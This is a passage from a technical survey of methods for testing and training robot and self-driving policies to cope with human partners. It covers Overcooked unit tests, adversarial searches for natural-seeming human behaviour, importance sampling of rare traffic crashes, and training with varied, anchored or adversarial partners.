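One of the state tests resembles the scene with the onion and the plate. The partner is already holding a plate, a pot needs an onion, and the robot is best placed to fetch it. Fetching the onion is right whatever kind of player she is, so the scene counts as a test of the state. If her hands were empty, the robot could reasonably fetch either a plate or an onion, depending on her habits. Knott and colleagues left out ambiguous cases like this, so their tests cover what happens after a wrong prediction better than they cover the prediction itself.

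In one of the partner tests, the robot is standing in the path of a partner who is carrying a soup and insists on delivering it. The robot has to get out of the way. It might have been able to stay where it was with a more accommodating partner, so the right action depends on the partner.

As described earlier, the robot can recognise a partner who has stopped moving only if it remembers past time steps. In this test, the partner leaves a finished soup unserved, and the robot has to serve it. If the robot waits too long, the pair loses points, but people also pause often while playing. When Knott and colleagues fitted a planning program to recorded human games, the best match paused on about 60% of time steps. If each pause were independent, a person who was still playing would pause for five steps in a row about 8% of the time and for ten steps about 0.6% of the time. A robot that takes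 over after five steps will often get in the way of someone who is merely slow.

To write the tests, the researchers listed situations a robot should handle and turned each into one or two concrete cases. They made several versions of each case, with objects and players in slightly different places, because a neural network may pass one version and fail another for no reason a person would recognise. They also played against trained robots, acted strangely on purpose, and added tests based on what they saw.

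A hand-built planning program, with its settings chosen to make it as capable as possible, showed that the tests could be passed. It passed 86% of the state tests, 95% of the partner tests and 75% of the memory tests. The program has essentially no memory, so it probably passed many of the memory tests by doing the most urgent job regardless of what its partner was doing. A good score on the memory tests therefore doesn't prove that a robot has noticed anything about its partner.

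### What the kitchen tests found

Knott and colleagues designed four new kitchens so that the tests would not be tailored to the kitchens they had practised on. Bottleneck has a narrow corridor, Room is a large open space, Center Objects has a central shortcut that usually only one player can use, and Center Pots has its pots in the middle. For each kitchen, they collected about 30 games between people and fitted the training clones to half of them.

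A robot's score on each test was its share of successes in 50 runs. The validation reward, included for comparison, was its average reward with 20 held-out partners. Ten of these partners were clones fitted to the other half of the games, and ten were planning programs with hand-picked habits. Each kind of robot was trained five times.

None of the trained robots scored above 65% on the tests, partly because of the human models themselves. Knott and colleagues ran the same tests on the best clone for each kitchen and on the planner they had fitted to human games, with the following results.

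| Human model | State tests | Partner tests | Memory tests | Validation reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best clone | 21% | 45% | 29% | 71.8 |
| Fitted planner | 81% | 74% | 53% | 77.7 |

The planner and the clone look nearly equal on validation reward, where they are only 8% apart, but the planner passes almost four times as many state tests. The clone can't handle most of the unusual situations, so a robot trained with it can't learn how a competent person would continue from them.

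Validation reward was also a misleading measure of "diverse starts", a change in training that begins each episode from a state taken from a human game. Diverse starts raised the scores in nearly every category of test, but validation reward stayed level for robots trained with clones and fell for those trained with planners. A designer who used validation reward to choose between training methods would have rejected a change that made the robots more robust. In Center Pots, however, robots trained with a planner did worse on the partner tests with diverse starts than without.

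The comparisons between training partners were less consistent:

- Training with 20 clones instead of one improved both the test scores and the reward, even though the clones differed only in their random starting values.
- Training with 20 planners instead of one usually had no effect or made both worse. Knott and colleagues suspect that the planners were too varied for the robot to learn from in the time it had.
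- Enlarging the group of planners, up to 500, raised every measure slowly, but robots trained with any group of planners alone did clearly worse than those trained with clones.
- A single planner gave better results on the state tests than a single clone, but this advantage disappeared once training used diverse starts.
- Ten clones and ten planners together gave about the same test scores as 20 clones, and a higher reward.

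The last result is weaker than it looks because the whole gain in reward came from the Bottleneck kitchen, and the validation partners were the same mixture of clones and planners.

Hand-written tests take little effort to run, so a designer can repeat them after every change. But they cover only the situations somebody thought of. An average score also doesn't show which tests the robot fails. A robot that never puts down a useless onion and one that never moves out of a partner's way could both score 80% but need different repairs.

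### Training a simulated person to cause failures

To look for failures that nobody thought of, a designer can keep the robot's policy fixed and use reinforcement learning to train a simulated person, called the adversary. The adversary's reward is the negative of the robot's, so it learns whatever behaviour makes the robot do worst.

In a shared task, searching for the human behaviour that makes a robot fail usually finds something useless. As Knott and colleagues point out, an adversary in Overcooked can stand in front of the serving counter for the whole game, and any robot would then score zero.

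He, Erickson and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier*, penalise the adversary for moving differently from the human model. If $\pi_R$ is the robot's policy and $\pi_H$ the human model, the adversary solves

$$\tilde\pi_H = \arg\max_{\pi'_H}\left[-R(\pi_R, \pi'_H) - \lambda\, D(\pi'_H \,\|\, \pi_H)\right].$$

Here $R$ is the expected total reward that the robot and the person share, and $D$ measures how far the adversary's behaviour is from the human model's. The number $\lambda$ sets the penalty for unnatural movement. At $\lambda = 0$ the adversary does anything that lowers $R$, and when $\lambda$ is very large it copies the human model.

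A second network, the discriminator, estimates $D$ by learning to tell the adversary's movements from the human model's. The two networks train in turns, the adversary to make the robot fail without being recognised, and the discriminator to recognise it. The discriminator needed only 40 example episodes, or ten minutes of movement.

No single $\lambda$ is obviously right, so the method, called RIGID, trains many adversaries with different values. It starts with values spread between 0.00001 and 10, then adds more where naturalness changes most sharply. It plots each adversary on a graph by naturalness and harm. Naturalness is the share of the adversary's episodes that the discriminator wrongly classifies as the original human model's, and harm is the robot's loss of reward, rescaled to between 0 and 1.

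The natural-adversarial frontier is the outer edge of these points, made up of the adversaries that no other adversary beats on both naturalness and harm. The area under the frontier is small for a robust robot, because harm drops quickly as the movements become more natural, and larger for a fragile one, because even quite natural movements do a lot of harm.

The search takes a moderate amount of computation. One frontier requires 54 adversaries, each needing about 12 hours on one processor core. The total is 648 core hours, or about ten hours on a machine with 64 cores.

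### What the adversaries found

He and colleagues tried this on a simulated robot arm that scratches a person's itch. The robot is attached to the chair she sits in. The itch is in the middle of either her forearm or her upper arm, and only she knows which. The pair earns reward when the robot scratches the right spot and loses some when it touches her elsewhere. An episode counts as a success if the robot keeps proper contact for 25 time steps.

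The simulated person and a robot first learned the task together. The researchers then froze the simulated person's behaviour and trained a new robot to assist that person. The new robot succeeded nearly 100% of the time with this partner.

The adversaries still found many failures, including ones with naturalness between 0.4 and 0.8. In some failures, the arm hit the person's head. So a robot with an almost perfect score failed when the person moved in ways the discriminator often couldn't distinguish from her normal movements.

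The researchers checked the frontier in virtual reality, using two robots trained in the same way from different random starting values. Eight people who had never used the system let the robots assist them, and one of the researchers deliberately tried to make the robots fail. All of their behaviour fell below the frontiers, meaning that for a given naturalness, RIGID had found something at least as harmful. The researcher also found that the robot with the larger area under its frontier was easier to make fail, and that extending an arm was enough to send it into an unstable spin.

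This is encouraging, but eight people behaving normally are a weak test of whether the search has found every failure. About two-thirds of groups of eight would include nobody with a habit that one person in 20 has. The researchers' experiments also show that the frontier is incomplete. When they replaced the discriminator with a statistical measure of distance, the search found some failures that the original had missed, although it missed others.

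They also asked 15 people to compare adversarial movements with those of the virtual-reality users. When the two had similar naturalness scores, people saw little difference in how closely they resembled the reference movements. In two smaller studies with five people each, movements with higher harm scores looked more dangerous to participants, and movements with higher naturalness scores looked more like the reference. Because the reference was always the simulated person, the ratings show that the discriminator measures similarity to her reasonably well, but not whether she moves like people who need an itch scratched.

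He and colleagues then compared four training methods. The success rates are with simulated people who behave normally.

| Training | Area under the frontier (lower is better) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with one simulated person | 0.630 | 1.00 |
| Three simulated people with different random starting values, trained together with one robot | 0.584 | 0.83 |
| PALM: varied itch positions and a learned summary of the person's movements | 0.668 | 0.95 |
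| Ordinary training, then more practice that included harmful adversaries | 0.473 | 1.00 |

According to the paper's text, the existing robustness methods reduced the area, but its table shows that PALM increased it. Training with three simulated people did reduce the area, but the resulting robot failed in one out of six ordinary episodes. The differences between the table's first three rows are also hard to interpret, because two robots that differ only in their random starting values can have visibly different areas, and the table gives only one figure per method.

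The fourth robot had the smallest area and kept its perfect success rate. The researchers had picked the most harmful adversaries with naturalness between 0.2 and 0.8 and used them in 15% of its further training. They then measured its area with the same kind of search that had found those adversaries. A search with a different measure of distance would be a fairer test, because it might find kinds of failure that the robot hadn't trained on.

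### Making dangerous traffic more common

An adversary can show that a failure exists, but a designer also wants to know how often it would happen. Importance sampling, a standard statistical method, can answer this by making rare events common and then giving each one less weight. If $p(x)$ is the probability of episode $x$ in ordinary traffic and $q(x)$ its probability in the altered test, then

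$$P(\text{crash}) = \sum_{x \in \text{crashes}} p(x) = \sum_{x \in \text{crashes}} q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

The designer samples episodes from $q$ and counts each crash as $p(x)/q(x)$ of a crash.

If the cut-in happens once in 10,000 episodes, and the policy crashes in a tenth of those episodes and in no others, the true crash rate is one in 100,000. In a test where half of the episodes contain a cut-in, each crash has a weight of $0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002$. A test of 1,000 episodes will produce about 50 crashes, so the estimated rate is $50 \times 0.0002/1000$, which is again one in 100,000. Its standard error is about 14%. The same precision would take about 5.3 million episodes of ordinary traffic.

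This works badly when the test alters many decisions, because the weights multiply. If altering one driver's choice raises the average squared weight from 1 to 1.1, altering three independent choices raises it to only 1.33, but altering 100 raises it to $1.1^{100}$, or almost 14,000. The estimate then depends on a few episodes with enormous weights, and most of the others contribute almost nothing.

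Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, avoid the problem by making only a selected car at a selected moment more likely to do something dangerous. Otherwise, cars behave naturally, and these unaltered decisions all have a weight of 1. This is reasonable because few road accidents involve many vehicles. In the United States in 2018, about 91.5% of fatal traffic injuries occurred in crashes with one or two vehicles.

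The definition of natural behaviour comes from recordings made in two driving projects at the University of Michigan. The selected data cover highway driving at 20 to 40 m/s and include about 14,000 lane changes. Once a second, a simulated driver either changes lanes to the left, changes lanes to the right, or picks one of 31 accelerations from −4 to 2 m/s². The probability of each choice is the frequency with which recorded drivers made it in a similar situation.

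A reinforcement learning method then estimates how dangerous each possible manoeuvre would be for the car under test. The designer often doesn't know exactly how that car will react, so the method uses a substitute for the car, such as a model of an earlier version. If the substitute is a poor match, the test makes the wrong manoeuvres more common. The estimated crash rate is still right on average as long as every manoeuvre that can lead to a crash has some chance of occurring, but the test takes longer to reach a given precision.

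Feng and colleagues tested two automated cars in a highway simulation, one controlled by a conventional driving model and one by reinforcement learning. They report that their method needed several orders of magnitude less testing than ordinary simulated traffic to reach the same accuracy.

Learning which manoeuvres are dangerous is itself difficult, because almost all simulated driving is uneventful. Liu and Feng analyse this in their 2024 commentary. Training changes a network in a direction estimated from a batch of examples. If only one example in 10,000 is critical and the rest cancel out on average, the rest add noise and no information. Discarding them reduces the variance of the estimate by a factor of at least 10,000, under the further assumption that critical examples are typically no larger in their effect than the others. Dense deep reinforcement learning, which the two researchers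 helped develop, trains the dangerous cars on this principle. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation*

 (2026) still counts it among the learning methods that can actively expose failures of automated cars.

Supporters and critics of the method agree that importance sampling can become very inefficient in complicated scenes. Liu and Feng note that this is why many tests use short scenes with few vehicles. A search limited to five-second cut-ins will not find a crash that starts with a misunderstanding half a minute earlier.

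### Choosing what the adversary may do

One objection to all of these searches is that they are uninformative at both extremes. An adversary with no restrictions just blocks the serving counter, while one that has to stay close to a human model can't reveal the behaviour that the model leaves out, which is what the designer most needs to know about.

The mathematics supports the second half of the objection. Suppose $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of the difference between two distributions. If the adversary always takes an action to which the model assigns probability $p$, this adds $\ln(1/p)$ to the divergence. Spoiling one soup gains the adversary 20 points, so the action is worthwhile if $\lambda \ln(1/p) < 20$. At a probability of one in 1,000, that means $\lambda$ below 2.9, and at one in a million, below about 1.4. If the model assigns the action zero probability,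 the penalty is infinite, and the adversary won't take it at any positive $\lambda$.

The penalty in He and colleagues' method has an upper limit, so their adversary can do things the model never does. But such behaviour falls at the unnatural end of the frontier, next to movements that no person would make. The discriminator also scores each moment separately, so it can't detect when ordinary postures form an odd sequence.

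Importance sampling has the same weakness. If no recorded driver made a particular lane change in a given situation, its estimated probability is zero unless the designer adjusts the estimate. Any crash it causes then gets zero weight and is left out of the result. Feng and colleagues used recordings made in daylight on dry roads. Their simulated drivers never brake harder than 4 m/s² and keep a constant speed while changing lanes. The resulting crash rates are unbiased for traffic like that, but they don't cover a driver who cuts in while braking hard in the rain. Inaccurate spacing between cars can also distort crash rates. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* gives the example of a roundabout where simulated cars keep different distances from each other than real cars do, so the simulation underestimates how often cars crash.

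The searches can still be useful despite this objection, because a designer can limit them to failures that a better robot could have avoided, instead of requiring natural behaviour. In the kitchen, the designer would reward the adversary for the difference between the best possible score with a given partner and the tested robot's score. The table illustrates this with invented scores.

| What the partner does | Best possible score | Tested robot's score | Difference |
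|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks the serving counter all game | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blocks it briefly, then leaves | 180 | 120 | 60 |
| Stops moving | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Plays normally | 200 | 190 | 10 |

An adversary that minimises the robot's score blocks the counter. One that maximises the difference between the best possible score and the robot's score stops moving, which shows the designer a behaviour the robot could learn to handle. The drawback is that someone has to estimate the best possible score, either by training a new robot with each partner or by using a capable planner.

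Zhang and colleagues apply a similar rule to driving. Their adversary, the "teacher", earns reward when the tested policy collides and loses reward when it collides itself in a separate run where it drives all the cars. It also earns reward for realism. The researchers replay the same dangerous movements in both runs, so the teacher has to avoid exactly what the tested policy faced. Policies trained on scenes that were not required to have a solution made extreme and unnecessary evasive manoeuvres in ordinary traffic.

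*Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Srinivasan, Paras and Bera, 2025) trains an adversarial car to make a highway driving policy fail, without requiring the car to drive naturally. The policy had been trained among cars that follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). The adversary gets 1 point if only the tested car crashes, 0.5 if both crash, and −1 if only the adversary crashes. It lowered the policy's reward, but because a shared crash still scores 0.5, it can do well by driving into the tested car. A designer can't tell whether such a crash is due to a weakness in the policy without checking whether the policy could have avoided it.

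In practice, a designer can set the limits in this order:

1. Rule out what is physically impossible, such as a car that brakes at 20 m/s².
2. Check whether a reference robot could have avoided the failure, as in the test for sudden lane changes.
3. Score recordings of real people with the naturalness measure, including the strangest ones, and allow at least as much as they did.
4. Search at several levels of naturalness and report the results for each.
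5. Write tests by hand for actions that the human model never takes.

The third step needs recordings that researchers often throw away. The games that Carroll and colleagues removed, in which players watched the robot or got in its way, would be especially useful. A naturalness measure that rates these games as impossible is too narrow.

### What a found failure proves

A failure found by the search proves that the policy fails with that behaviour, from that starting position, in that simulator. One failure is enough to disprove a claim that the robot always copes, but it doesn't show whether a person would behave that way, or how often. A naturalness of 0.6 means that the discriminator classifies 60% of the adversary's episodes as coming from the human model, not that 60% of people move like this.

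The designer should first repeat the failure from slightly different positions. If it disappears when the person's hand starts two centimetres to the left, it may depend on a coincidence, although many such coincidences together can still be dangerous. The designer should then check whether people ever do something similar, either in recordings or when asked to try it in virtual reality. Estimating how often the failure would happen requires importance sampling with a believable model of ordinary behaviour. The designer should fix a failure that can seriously injure someone even if nobody can estimate its frequency.

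A search that finds no failures proves much less than one that finds a failure. The policy may be robust, but the adversary may also have trained badly, or the limit on its behaviour may have excluded the actions that make the policy fail. A designer can check the search by planting a known fault, such as making the robot ignore everyone approaching from the left. If the search misses that fault, finding none in other robots is little evidence that they are robust.

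Each confirmed failure should become a hand-written test that later versions of the policy must pass. The search also has to start again after every repair, because the old adversary learned to exploit the old policy. A new policy that withstands that adversary may still fail on human behaviour that the old policy handled well.

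## Training with better and more varied human models

When tests show that a policy depends too heavily on its human model, the designer can train it again with different partners. There are four main ways to do this, and they address different causes of failure:

- A more accurate model of one person helps a robot that is too sure about what the person wants.
- A group of different partners helps a robot that has learned private conventions or met too few situations.
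- Self-play with a penalty for departing from recorded human behaviour replaces private conventions with human ones.
- Adversarial partners help a robot whose training partners always gave way.

None of these training methods fully prepares a robot for people who change their habits in response to it, because the robot must also adapt while it is running.

### A person who avoids risk

The risk-aware model that Kwon and colleagues tested in 2020 distorts rewards as well as probabilities. A gain of $R$ points counts as $R^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, so each extra point matters less than the one before. Losses have their own exponent and a multiplier that can make them count for more than gains.

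The cup-stacking experiment shows why both distortions matter. A stable tower always earned 20 points. An unstable one earned 105 but collapsed 80% of the time, so it was worth 21 points on average. Under the noisily rational model, people should therefore be slightly more likely to build the unstable tower, but the ten people in the laboratory built the stable one in 75% of trials. For illustration, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and the earlier $\gamma = 0.6$, the 20% chance of success counts as 26%, which on its own would favour the unstable tower. But 105 points count as only 10.2 and 20 points as 4.5, so the unstable tower is worth 2.7 and the stable one 4.5.

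The extra detail improves predictions only when the decision is close. When one option in the driving survey was clearly better, participants chose it 93% of the time. When the light usually turned red, both models predicted drivers equally well, because stopping was both cautious and correct. The risk-aware model predicted drivers better only when the light rarely turned red and people stopped anyway.

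The model also has drawbacks. Its additional parameters can overfit a small data set, and the robot needs the payoffs and probabilities behind the person's choice. Experimenters can state these in a laboratory, but a car on a highway has to estimate what the driver in the next lane stands to gain from changing lanes. The experiments with people also covered only single choices, while merging involves a series of choices.

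### A person with habits

The noisily rational model mispredicts the commuter who takes the longer route every day because it treats each morning as a fresh decision. In 2022, Laidlaw and Dragan proposed a model in which the person chooses once, among whole policies:

$$p(\pi) \propto e^{\beta J(\pi)}$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the total reward she can expect from following policy $\pi$. Under this distribution, called the Boltzmann policy distribution, policies with higher expected reward are more likely, but she keeps whichever one she has. The robot uses the distribution as its initial belief about a new partner and updates it by Bayes' rule after each action the partner takes.

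Suppose that 73% of people habitually walk clockwise round a kitchen, 27% walk the other way, and everyone follows their own habit 95% of the time. The robot first predicts a 71% chance that a person will walk clockwise. After watching that person make one anticlockwise trip, it predicts an 84% chance that the next will be anticlockwise too, and after two, 94%. A noisily rational model with the same starting prediction would still predict a 71% chance of a clockwise trip.

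There are far too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan trained a network that receives the state and a random vector. Each vector produces a different policy, and training favours policies that earn a high reward and differ from one another. They trained a second network on thousands of simulated games to predict a player's next action from her moves so far.

They tested the predictions on recorded games between people in three Overcooked layouts. The noisily rational model and a self-play policy did no better than random guessing. The Boltzmann policy distribution did nearly as well as behaviour cloning, without training on any recordings. However, it needs to know the person's goal, which is obvious in Overcooked. It also assumes that the person pursues that goal fairly well, so it would be a poor model of a child who stands in the way to see what the robot does.

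Robots trained with partners drawn from this distribution also scored consistently higher with a cloned person than robots trained with the noisily rational model. Laidlaw and Dragan didn't test them with live people. Surprisingly, robots that could remember their partner's earlier actions did about as well as robots that couldn't, which Laidlaw and Dragan suspect is because policies with memory are hard to train. It is also possible that the robots benefited mainly from practising with many different partners, and hardly at all from working out which one they had.

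### Training with a group of partners

A robot gains little from private conventions when it trains with a group of partners. In the corridor example, if half of its partners keep left and half keep right, no fixed habit works well, so the robot does better by watching which way its partner moves.

The simplest way to build a group of training partners is fictitious co-play. It trains several policies by self-play from different random starting values and saves an early, a middle and a late version of each. The robot then trains with these fixed policies. Practicing with the clumsy early versions helps prepare it to work with beginners.

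A finite group of partners still leaves gaps between its members' playing styles. Generative methods are designed to fill these gaps by training a network on the group's games. The network compresses each game into a short list of numbers that describes the player's style, then learns to reproduce the player's actions from that list. Choosing new numbers creates a new partner. These partners are mostly blends of the original styles, so the method is unlikely to produce one who does something none of the original players did.

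The evidence that generated partners are better than a saved group is mixed. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (Yang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in four kitchens where each player sees only the area nearby. With 12 held-out partners, GAMMA, which generates partners, scored 163 in the open kitchen, while fictitious co-play, which uses a saved group, scored 142. In the other three kitchens, the two were within about two points of each other. The paper's own method also generates partners, but it teaches the robot to estimate where an unseen partner is and what she will do next. It scored 249 in the open kitchen and had the highest average in all four, although its lead in one was well within the margin of error. This suggests that a robot that loses sight of its partner needs more than variety in training.

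### Partners who avoid certain states

Separate self-play runs can produce very similar policies. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) train more varied partners by penalising them for entering particular states. A partner penalised for entering the space beside one pot, for example, may carry its onions to the other. It is still trained to serve soup, so its behaviour remains sensible, unlike that of a partner that moves at random.

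The method trains two policies at once, one for the robot and one for its partners. Each round has five steps:

1. The program picks one or more states from earlier games to block.
2. The partner policy receives the list of blocked states and plays with copies of itself. It earns the usual reward minus a penalty that grows as the game gets closer to a blocked state.
3. The program chooses a partner for the robot, with equal chances of a copy of the robot and the partner policy.
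4. The robot plays with that partner and learns from the ordinary reward. It doesn't know which states the partner is avoiding.
5. The program saves the new states and estimates how much blocking each state costs.

The cost is the difference $\Delta V$ between the expected reward at the start of a normal game and at the start of one with state $\tilde s$ blocked. It determines how often the program blocks that state again:

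$$P(\tilde s) \propto e^{-\beta\,\Delta V(\tilde s)}$$

The value of $\beta$ rises from 0 to 1 during training, so at first every state is equally likely. At $\beta = 1$, a state comes up about 12 times less often if blocking it loses 3 points than if blocking it loses 0.5. Raising $\beta$ gradually removes partners who can't do the job, such as one who never picks up a plate.

The table gives average scores with partners from other training runs of the same method, published in May 2026.

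| Layout | Ordinary self-play | Fictitious co-play | Generated partners (GAMMA) | State blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 187 | 227 | 182 | 256 |
| Coordination Ring | 41 | 166 | 142 | 316 |
| Forced Coordination | 10 | 140 | 129 | 160 |
| Counter Circuit | 32 | 107 | 74 | 168 |

Some of this lead comes from better cooking. In Counter Circuit, state-blocking robots scored 246 with copies of themselves and 168 with partners from other runs, while robots trained with fictitious co-play scored about 105 with both. The state-blocking robots lost more when the partner changed, but they started from a much higher score. Kang and colleagues also tuned their own method for each environment but followed the published implementations of the others.

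State-blocking robots also did best with partners trained by other methods. In a test with 40 people, they had the highest average score in each of the five layouts. Each person played 60-second games without knowing which method had produced the robot. The state-blocking robots bumped into people least often per soup delivered, and participants rated them the smoothest to work with.

The state-avoiding partners and the copies of the robot are both necessary. Removing the state-avoiding partners lowered the score in Counter Circuit from 168 to 38, and removing the copies lowered it to 69.

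### Many partners in many kitchens

A robot trained in one kitchen may be useless in another. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* varies both the partner and the kitchen, in two stages. In the first, several partner policies train by self-play in many generated kitchens, which differ in the placement of onions, pots and serving hatches. The program saves early, middle and late versions of six of these policies. In the second stage, a new policy, which controls the robot, trains with the saved partners in generated kitchens.

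With so much changing at once, the robot has trouble learning what matters, so it also has to predict the next state from what it has seen and its own action. Because the next state depends on what the partner does, the network must represent her behaviour to predict well. Removing the prediction task clearly lowered scores with unfamiliar partners.

This robot was tested in the five standard Overcooked layouts, none of which it had trained in. Most of its competitors had trained separately in each layout, but it still had the highest average score with partners from other training runs and with models trained to imitate people. The robots trained in a single layout failed in 100 other generated kitchens. In a user study with 73 people, covering the Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit layouts, the robot trained with both kinds of variety scored significantly higher than all five of its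 competitors. People also rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating, and said it got in their way less.

In a simpler game, two players earn a reward by standing on the same one of two goals. Policies trained by self-play in varied layouts coped with new goal positions, but their scores dropped with unfamiliar partners. When both the goals and the partner were new, these policies earned about half as much as the robot trained with both varied layouts and varied partners. So varied layouts didn't prevent private conventions in this game.

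Partner variety alone does not explain the result in Overcooked. This group scored 0.299 on a measure of how differently partners act in the same state, slightly below fictitious co-play (0.309) and far below CoMeDi (0.429), which deliberately makes partners incompatible. A diversity score alone is therefore not enough to choose a group of partners.

The main drawback is the amount of computation. Each agent trained for about 3 billion steps, compared with 30 million for state blocking, and each of the two stages took about a day on a cluster of powerful graphics cards. But one robot can then work in many kitchens. Neither project tested the other's method, so it is unclear which would do better with people in a kitchen known in advance.

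### Self-play anchored to recordings of people

Training with varied partners can teach a robot to wait and see what someone does, but a robot at a junction has no time for that and needs to know the convention people actually follow. Cornelisse and colleagues get this convention from a small amount of recorded driving.

They first fit a behaviour clone $\tau$, called the anchor, to the recordings and then stop changing it. Next, they train a policy $\pi_\theta$ from scratch by self-play, with the loss

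$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \rho_{\pi_\theta}}\!\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\tau(\cdot \mid o)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid o)\big)\right].$$

The first term is the usual loss of PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and lowering it raises the reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the anchor's action probabilities and the policy's, averaged over the observations $o$ that the policy itself encounters. If the anchor brakes 80% of the time in some situation, the penalty is zero for a policy that also brakes 80% of the time and $0.83\lambda$ for one that brakes 20% of the time. Cornelisse and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.075. Copies of the policy drive all the cars, so the penalty also makes the robot's training partners more humanlike.

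They tested the policies in 10,000 held-out scenes, using replayed human traffic in place of people. The table also gives the results of SMART, a model that learned only by imitating the recordings.

| Human driving used | Anchored self-play: at-fault collisions | Anchored self-play: left the road | Imitation: at-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 0.6% | – |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% | 25.0% |
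| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 12.5% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% | 6.9% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| 52 days | not tested | not tested | 1.6% |

Training with an anchor fitted to half an hour of driving removed two-thirds of the at-fault collisions and gave a lower collision rate than imitation achieved with 52 days of driving. The differences between 30 minutes, 3 hours and 30 hours are within the margin of error. The anchors drove poorly themselves, so a clone can be a useful guide to how people drive without being a good driver. The anchor fitted to 30 minutes reached its destination safely in only 37% of scenes, compared with 97% for the policy trained with it.

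The improvement looks smaller when off-road failures are included. If no episode had both kinds of failure, the total failure rate was 2.7% without human data, 2.8% with 10 minutes of it, 2.1% with 30 minutes and 1.8% with 3 hours. Some of the increase in off-road failures may come from the human data. When the researchers converted recorded human drives into the simulator's actions and replayed them, the simulator counted 1.2% as leaving the road, so a policy may be copying paths that the simulator wrongly penalises.

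Anchoring also made the remaining collisions milder. The share with a change of speed above 15 mph, where the risk of serious injury rises substantially, fell from 23.3% to 2.0%. The anchored cars kept longer distances, cut in less and gave way at junctions. They also took an average of 64 steps to finish a scene instead of 38, so some of the safety gain probably comes from no longer rushing.

Cornelisse and colleagues also trained policies directly among replayed cars. In the same kind of traffic, these policies had at-fault collision rates of 0.2–0.3%, lower than any anchored policy's. But when copies of the policy drove the other cars, their collision rates were 0.8–1.2%, compared with 0.2% or less for policies anchored to at least 30 minutes of driving. Choosing by replay score alone would have favored the policies that did worse among cars that react.

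The method does little to prepare the robot for a sudden lane change. Thirty minutes of recordings is about 200 clips of nine seconds. If a close cut-in happens in one clip out of 10,000, the chance that the recordings contain one is 2%. The anchored copies also cut in less often than ordinary self-play cars, so the robot may get less practice with cut-ins. In 200 especially difficult scenes, the at-fault rate rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%, partly because replayed cars cut into the robot's lane, leaving it almost no room to react.

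### A small anchor or a large one

*SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) anchors self-play to a large traffic model instead of a small clone. According to Cornelisse and colleagues, that model was trained on the full Waymo data set of 500,000 scenes. It takes the whole scene as input, while each car in self-play observes only its surroundings. *SPACER* adds the log-probability the large model gives each action to the reward, and also penalises divergence from the model's action probabilities.

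They argue that self-play takes cars into situations that no recording contains, and that a large model trained on more data should give better guidance there. The disadvantage is that this model has to evaluate every training batch. They trained for 1 billion steps, compared with 20 billion for Cornelisse and colleagues, who attribute the difference mainly to the computation needed to run such a model.

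The two projects also measure divergence in opposite directions. Chang and colleagues use $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, which is very large when the policy often does something that the reference model almost never does. Suppose the reference model swerves 0.1% of the time in some situation, and the policy swerves 90% of the time and otherwise acts like the reference model. Chang and colleagues' divergence is then 5.9, while the one in Cornelisse and colleagues' loss is 2.3. The weights on the penalties differ, so these numbers don't show which policy would swerve more. But at equal weight, the first direction penalises rare manoeuvres more, and a sudden lane change may require one.

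Both methods made self-play more realistic. On a score that compares simulated traffic with recordings, Chang and colleagues' policy rose from 0.710 to 0.741, and Cornelisse and colleagues' policy rose from 0.680 to 0.725 with the small anchor. The final scores aren't directly comparable because the starting points differed. Pedestrians and cyclists followed their recorded paths during Chang and colleagues' main training, so the anchor wasn't the only source of human behaviour. In Cornelisse and colleagues' tests, the imitation model had the highest realism score, 0.755, but collided more often than anchored self-play, so a more realistic policy isn't always safer.

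Chang and colleagues' policy is particularly useful for training or testing another robot because, unlike replayed traffic, it can react to what that robot does. It also simulates about 212 scenes per second, compared with 22.5 for the large model.

### Adversarial partners

Anchored and varied partners all try to do their job, whereas an adversary tries to make the robot fail and so can produce the cut-ins that the other methods leave out. Srinivasan and colleagues trained adversarial cars to make a highway policy fail, then trained a second policy among those cars. The second policy earned more reward and lasted longer in adversarial traffic than the first. They don't report collision rates, and they tested the second policy only among adversaries, so the experiment doesn't show whether it drives worse in ordinary traffic.

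A robot trained against an adversary may become too timid. Suppose, with invented numbers, that overtaking gains the robot 0.05 points, but a sudden cut-in while it overtakes causes a crash that loses it 2 points. Overtaking is worthwhile as long as the chance of a cut-in is below about 2.4%. The robot should therefore overtake if the real chance is one in 10,000. But if an adversary cuts in during half of the training episodes, the robot learns never to overtake.

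Cut-ins are rare, so training with a realistic number would teach the robot almost nothing about them. The designer can instead train the robot's response to a cut-in separately from its earlier decisions, by starting the dangerous episodes when the other car begins to move across. The designer can use as many of these episodes as the robot needs, because braking early is right once a slower car is 8 metres ahead, however rare that situation is. The robot can't learn from them to avoid overtaking, because they begin after it has decided whether to overtake. It could still learn to brake for every small sideways movement, so some episodes should include cars that drift towards the line and go back.

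Direct evidence of timidity is limited. The closest example is Zhang and colleagues' driving policies, which made unnecessary evasive manoeuvres. In He and colleagues' itch-scratching experiment, by contrast, some practice with adversaries didn't lower the robot's success with normal partners.

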